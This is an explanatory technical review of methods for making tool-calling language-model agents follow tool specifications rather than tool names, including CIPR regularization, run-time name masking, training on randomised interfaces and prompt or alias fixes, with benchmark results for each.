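An agent can check a doubtful tool only if it reads the specification closely enough to notice the problem. Developers can change the model's input during use, or they can train the model to rely less on names. Function masking does the latter by replacing names with random strings during training. But the model still receives real names in use, and it can still learn other shortcuts, such as choosing the first tool on the list.

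### How CIPR compares two versions of a tool list

In October 2026, Tajdini and colleagues proposed Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR), which trains a model to make the same choice when the same tools appear under different labels and in a different order. For each training example, it does three things:

1. It gives the tools and their parameters neutral names, such as `function_01` and `arg_01`.
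2. It makes an altered copy of the list. Every tool gains a degraded twin, whose description says that it is deprecated or slower, for example, or whose schema lacks an argument the task needs. All the tools then get new labels and a new order.
3. It penalises the model for dividing its choices differently between equivalent tools on the two lists.

The researchers build the altered copy themselves, so they know which tools correspond and need no extra labelled data.

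The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the model takes action *a* with the neutral list, and *q*(*a*) the probability with the altered list. An action is a call to one of the tools or an answer without a call. Then

*D*(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σₐ *q*(*a*) ln[ *q*(*a*) / *p*(*a*) ].

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The penalty moves *q* towards *p* and treats *p* as fixed.

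Suppose a user asks whether it is raining in Lyon, and the model can choose between a current-weather tool and a weekly-forecast tool. The probabilities are invented, and only one tool has a twin, to keep the example short.

| Tool | Neutral list | New labels only | Twin added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current weather | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Weekly forecast | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Deprecated copy of current weather | Not listed | Not listed | 0.1 |
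| Divergence from the neutral list | 0 | 0.22 | 2.44 |

With new labels only, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22. The twin isn't on the neutral list, so its *p* would be zero and the formula would divide by zero. CIPR substitutes a tiny constant, here 10⁻¹². The twin's share contributes 0.1 ln(0.1/10⁻¹²) = 2.53, so even occasional calls to the deprecated copy greatly increase the divergence.

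CIPR makes both comparisons during training and adds them to the ordinary loss:

*L* = *L*(task) + λ₁*D*(rescoring) + λ₂*D*(rollout),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty. For the rescoring term, the method keeps one of the model's responses, changes only the tool labels in it, and compares the model's probabilities at each decision. For the rollout term, the model writes four new responses to each list, including the twins, and the method compares the averages. The model may need to reason differently when the available tools change, so holding it to one response would be unfair.

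A model that always chose the weekly forecast on both lists would receive no penalty, so it still has to learn which tool is right from the task loss, which depends on whether the calls are correct.

### What CIPR added on function calls

Tajdini and colleagues tested CIPR on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) with 13 kinds of change not used in training. Some added typos to the request or distracting tools to the list. The others offered two tools for the same job, with the price or response time in each description. The more expensive or slower tool kept the familiar name, and the better one got a new one. In one example, `religion.get_origin` cost $0.210 per call and `religion.get_origin_1` cost $0.010.

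In explicit requests, the user asked for a cheap or fast option, and in implicit requests, the user only asked the agent to describe the tools before deciding. The table gives the percentage of fully correct calls. "Changed" is the average of three groups: typos and distractors, explicit requests, and implicit requests. "Altered lists" means training with the twins and new labels but without the KL penalty.

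| Model and training | Names shown | Ordinary | Changed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, as released | Original | 63.7 | 33.9 | 29.8 |
| Same | Neutral | 61.5 | 43.2 | 18.3 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | Original | 73.3 | 40.6 | 32.7 |
| Same | Neutral | 70.7 | 49.5 | 21.2 |
| Altered lists | Neutral | 74.0 | 54.2 | 19.8 |
| CIPR | Neutral | 74.9 | 56.1 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, as released | Original | 84.2 | 73.9 | 10.2 |
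| Standard reinforcement learning | Original | 84.8 | 76.4 | 8.4 |
| Same | Neutral | 84.6 | 73.4 | 11.1 |
| Altered lists | Neutral | 84.8 | 79.7 | 5.1 |
| CIPR | Neutral | 85.0 | 80.7 | 4.2 |

Standard reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 9.6 points on ordinary interfaces and 6.7 points on changed ones, so the gap widened from 29.8 to 32.7 points even though the model improved on both. The gap can also make a less accurate model look better. The released model with neutral names had a slightly smaller gap than the CIPR model but made far fewer correct calls.

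CIPR's accuracy on changed interfaces was 15.5 points higher than that of standard training. Neutral names account for 8.9 of those points, training on altered lists for 4.7, and the KL penalty for 1.9. Tajdini and colleagues trained each version once, so a difference as small as 1.9 points could be partly due to chance variation in training.

The test also partly resembles the training, because some of the twins were described as slower and half of the price and speed tests concerned speed. On Qwen2.5-3B, the penalty helped more with speed than with price.

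Before any of this training, Qwen3.5-4B had a gap of only 10.2 points. When the user asked for a cheap or fast option, the released model made a correct call 83.1% of the time, almost as often as on ordinary tasks, even though the worse tool had the familiar name. Nearly all of the gap came from the implicit version, where the model scored 55.3%. In that version the user stated no preference, so an agent that called the more expensive tool wasted money but didn't misunderstand what the tool did.

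CIPR raised Qwen3.5-4B's score on the implicit version to 73.0%, mostly by reducing calls to the more expensive or slower tool. It also made the model slightly more likely to call no tool. In one case, the trained model compared two tools for changing a burger order, recommended the cheaper one and asked whether to go ahead. The scorer counted this as a failure, though a user might have welcomed the question.

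CIPR did less well on other benchmarks. On the damaged lists in RoTBench, Qwen3.5-4B scored 49.0% after training on altered lists and 39.7% after CIPR, both with neutral names. In τ²-bench's simulated shop, where tasks take many turns, the CIPR model scored 57.3 on the ordinary interface, against 66.7 for standard training with the original names. The shop results have wide margins of error, but they show no sign that CIPR's gains on single calls carry over to longer tasks.

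### Swapped names still mislead the trained model

The WebShop results are more direct evidence of whether training can make a model disregard a false name. Tajdini and colleagues found that AgentLM-7B, the fine-tuned shopping agent that failed the PIPE test, earned a reward of 78.9 when its actions were named `search` and `click`, but only 5.5 when they were renamed `find` and `press`.

They then trained a copy of the model to match the original's behaviour while seeing neutral names, with the rescoring penalty added. These are the rewards before and after:

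| Names the model sees | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| `find` and `press` | 5.5 | 76.0 |
| Neutral labels | 75.7 | 81.0 |
| `search` and `click`, swapped | 0 | 0 |

Training restored almost all the performance lost when action names were replaced with synonyms. It did not help when names were swapped, so that `search` performs a click and `click` performs a search. The trained model didn't need the familiar names, since it could use actions with neutral labels, but it failed every time those names were swapped.

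The BFCL results show the same limit. On explicit requests with the better tool listed first, the CIPR version of Qwen2.5-3B was correct 60.5% of the time with neutral names but only 28.7% with the original ones. The model with standard training scored 59.7% and 29.6%, so CIPR did not reduce the effect of familiar names. It did make the model rely less on list order. With neutral names and the worse tool listed first, the CIPR version scored 46.9%, compared with 32.4% for standard training.

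CIPR's training never includes a false name, which may explain the failure. The models that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned on placeholder names may have failed for the same reason.

### Hiding names at run time

CIPR therefore keeps the names hidden when the agent is in use. An adapter, a small program between the harness and the model, replaces the names in the tool list, the request and earlier turns. When the model calls `function_01`, the adapter translates the call back and runs the real tool. If a developer swaps two names, the model's input stays the same.

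The adapter recovered most of the lost performance on WebShop without any training. With the adapter, the released AgentLM-7B scored 75.7, only 3.2 points below its score with the original names. This is surprising, because the same model had almost completely failed on WebShop with PIPE's meaningless symbols. The form of the label or the wording of the instructions seems to strongly affect this model's performance.

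Hiding the names makes an agent depend on descriptions that may be wrong. As with PA-Tool's renaming, the original name may have been the only accurate clue to what a tool does. The adapter also hides any contradiction between a tool's name and its description. If an agent sees `function_01` instead of `archive_records` beside a warning about permanent deletion, it has no reason to suspect a mistake. It will avoid the tool when asked to archive records, which is the safe choice, but it can't report that the developer may have written the wrong description.

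Models not trained for neutral names also lose some accuracy on ordinary tasks when given them. On BFCL, the loss was small for both released models and 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B after standard training. For Qwen3.5-4B after standard training, neutral names barely lowered accuracy on ordinary lists but lowered it by 3.0 points on changed ones.

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, found that the effect of replacing function names with strings such as `fn_1748c5`, while keeping the descriptions, depended on the model. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate fell from 54% to 27%, but the other eight open models changed by at most 3 points. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 14-billion-parameter model lost 3 points and the 32-billion-parameter model lost none. Qwen3-4B also did as well with names but no descriptions as with both, so either one was usually enough for it to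 find the right tool.

In *Live API-Bench* (2025), however, agents performed slightly worse on one of three datasets and much worse on the other two when the functions were named `func1`, `func2` and so on. Some of its collections contain more than 100 tools, while Liu and colleagues' domains have 13 to 18 each. A long list of similar tools may be much harder to search by description alone.

### Training on many altered interfaces

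A developer who wants to leave the names visible can train the model on many versions of the interface. This approach, called domain randomisation, comes from robotics, where researchers vary the lighting or friction in a simulator so that a robot copes better with the real world. In May 2026, *AgentRobustBench* applied it to tool calls under the name ToolRL-DR.

The researchers used the reinforcement-learning recipe that Tajdini and colleagues later used as their baseline, but replaced its roughly 4,000 ordinary training examples with altered ones. These had typos, reworded descriptions, distracting tools, or misleading information about price and speed. They then tested the model on 199 ordinary tasks and 3,522 altered versions. In some altered tasks, the more expensive tool had a suffix such as `_Budget`, so its name contradicted the price in its description.

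For each version of Qwen2.5-3B, the table shows accuracy on ordinary tasks and the points lost on two kinds of altered task. The last column covers tasks in which the first tool call returned an error, such as a timeout, and the model had to try again.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Loss: price and speed | Loss: failed first call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Standard | 63.8 | 45.0 | 31.5 |
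| Altered examples | 64.3 | 33.1 | 23.1 |

Training on altered examples cut the loss on price and speed by about a quarter without lowering ordinary accuracy. The most common remaining error was choosing a tool because its name suggested it was cheap or fast, even though its description contradicted this. The training examples had included this kind of conflict, but the model still often relied on the name.

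The improvement on failed calls surprised the researchers, since no training example contained a failed call. But failed calls had lowered the released model's performance about as much before any training. Standard training made that drop larger, and training on the altered examples mostly reversed the increase. The model trained on altered examples also gave up less often, making no second call in 34.2% of its failures on these tasks, compared with 47.0% after standard training.

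The researchers also measured how much the training carried over to new kinds of change. Training without the price and speed examples raised accuracy on those tests from 18.8% to 23.0%. Training on a set of the same size that included them raised it to 30.3%. So a little over a third of the improvement came from practice on other changes.

Liu and colleagues found even less transfer when they changed the structure of the tool list. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, either on the ordinary interface or on a mixture of seven interfaces that included the four below. The underlying actions were the same in every interface. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

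| Interface | Untrained | Trained on ordinary interface | Trained on mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77 | 82 | 81 |
| All functions merged into one tool | 36 | 47 | 79 |
| Several calls needed for each action | 28 | 30 | 62 |
| Functions must be looked up before use | 7 | 13 | 75 |

With the merged tool, the untrained model often repeated the habit of agents in the PIPE test. It should have called `execute` and set the operation to `set_thermostat`, but it called `set_thermostat` directly, and the environment rejected the call. Training on the ordinary interface did little to stop this, but training on the merged one largely did.

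In a related experiment with supervised fine-tuning, scores rose by 14.6 points on interfaces included in the training and by 8.8 on new combinations of the same changes. On new kinds of change, they moved by −2.4 and +1.2 points. On four existing benchmarks, scores rose by only 3 points for trained interfaces and 0.3 for the rest. The model learned to handle more interfaces, but it didn't learn to follow specifications in general.

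Feedback on invalid calls also mattered. When the environment rejected them, training on the interface with several calls per action raised Qwen3-4B's score on the look-up interface, which wasn't in the training, from 7% to 49%. When the environment instead carried out invalid calls without flagging them, the score stayed below 10%. Accepting old names during training therefore removes a reason for the model to learn the new ones.

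### Masking in a model that checks calls

Function masking can also help train a second model that checks the agent's calls. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ToolPRM*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to score a call while the agent is still writing it. The agent proposes several function names, the checker scores each one, and the search keeps only those with the highest scores. The search repeats this for each parameter and its value, so it can drop a wrong choice before the agent completes the call.

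The researchers masked the names in part of the checker's training data and measured the effect on a 1.5-billion-parameter Hammer model:

| Set-up | Average accuracy on BFCL |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 82.79 |
| With a checker trained without masking | 84.90 |
| With a checker trained with masking | 85.61 |

Masking added 0.71 points, a quarter of the total improvement. The experiment probably understates what masking can do, because the agent had already trained with masked names. But the tool names in BFCL are accurate, so the result doesn't show whether the checker would reject a tool with a suitable name and the wrong description.

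### Cheaper changes to the tool list

A prompt change can reduce some problems without training. When Liu and colleagues added one sentence to Qwen3-4B's prompt explaining how to call the tools, the model's success rate rose from 36% to 64% with the merged tool and from 7% to 52% when it had to look functions up first. The rate rose only from 28% to 34% when each action took several calls. An instruction seems to work best when the model needs to know one simple rule.

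With the merged tool, forcing the model's first call to match the schema raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's success rate from 7% to 74% but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's by 12 points. A newer model that already follows the schema may have nothing to gain from the restriction.

A developer can also list a tool's old name as an alias beside the new one. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini 30 tasks with altered tool names and descriptions, and it completed 21. When they listed an alias beside each altered name, it completed all 30. Aliases suit a tool whose name has changed but whose function has not. They would make matters worse for a tool whose behaviour has changed, because the old name would lead the agent to expect the old behaviour.

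Another option is to supply the tool that the model expects. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) describes tests in which gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, called `apply_patch` 860 times although no such tool was on its list. The failure disappeared when the researchers added the tool. PA-Tool similarly changes names to suit the model, though a familiar name can be less precise, as when it changed `ProductComparison` to `compare_options`. Both changes are quick and leave the model unchanged, but they don't teach it to read a specification.

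### Evidence from larger models

The training results come from small models. CIPR's largest model has 9 billion parameters, and its gap of 5.4 points was no better than the 4-billion-parameter version's 4.2. ToolRL-DR used a 3-billion-parameter model, and Liu and colleagues trained models of 4 and 7 billion. Larger models have been tested with changed tools, but those tests don't show how these training methods would affect larger models.

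In *AgentRobustBench*, size alone didn't solve the problem. The 8-billion-parameter version of LoopTool, a family of models trained for tool use, lost 42.9 points on the price and speed tests, and the 32-billion-parameter version lost 50.9. OpenAI's o4-mini, from 2025, lost 32.6 points, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter model trained on altered examples. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Qwen3.5-4B, which lost only about a point in Tajdini and colleagues' explicit version. The studies used different requests and scoring, so the models' ages may not be the only reason for the difference.

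Newer and larger models did well when a name was unfamiliar but not false. Zheng and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks with altered names, which ranged from readable aliases to internal codes. The models succeeded in 93.0% of these tasks on average, compared with 97.9% of ordinary tasks.

Changes in structure still affect how well recent commercial models perform. Liu and colleagues found that the success rates of GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash each varied by 32 points across 13 equivalent interfaces. Both did worst when the list covered all 168 functions at once. The researchers didn't test either model with meaningless or misleading names.

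MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reports the same problem with its large model M2 in *Aligning to What?*. The company first trained M2 on more and more tools. Benchmark scores rose, but performance dropped sharply when the harness changed slightly. MiniMax concluded that the model also had to learn to handle changes in tool information, prompts and the environment.

MiniMax reports that a later model, M2.5, solved 79.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with one unfamiliar coding harness and 76.1% with another. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 78.9% and 75.9% with the same two harnesses. Both models evidently coped with different tools and prompts. But a working harness gives its tools sensible names, so neither model had to choose between a tool's name and a specification that contradicted it.
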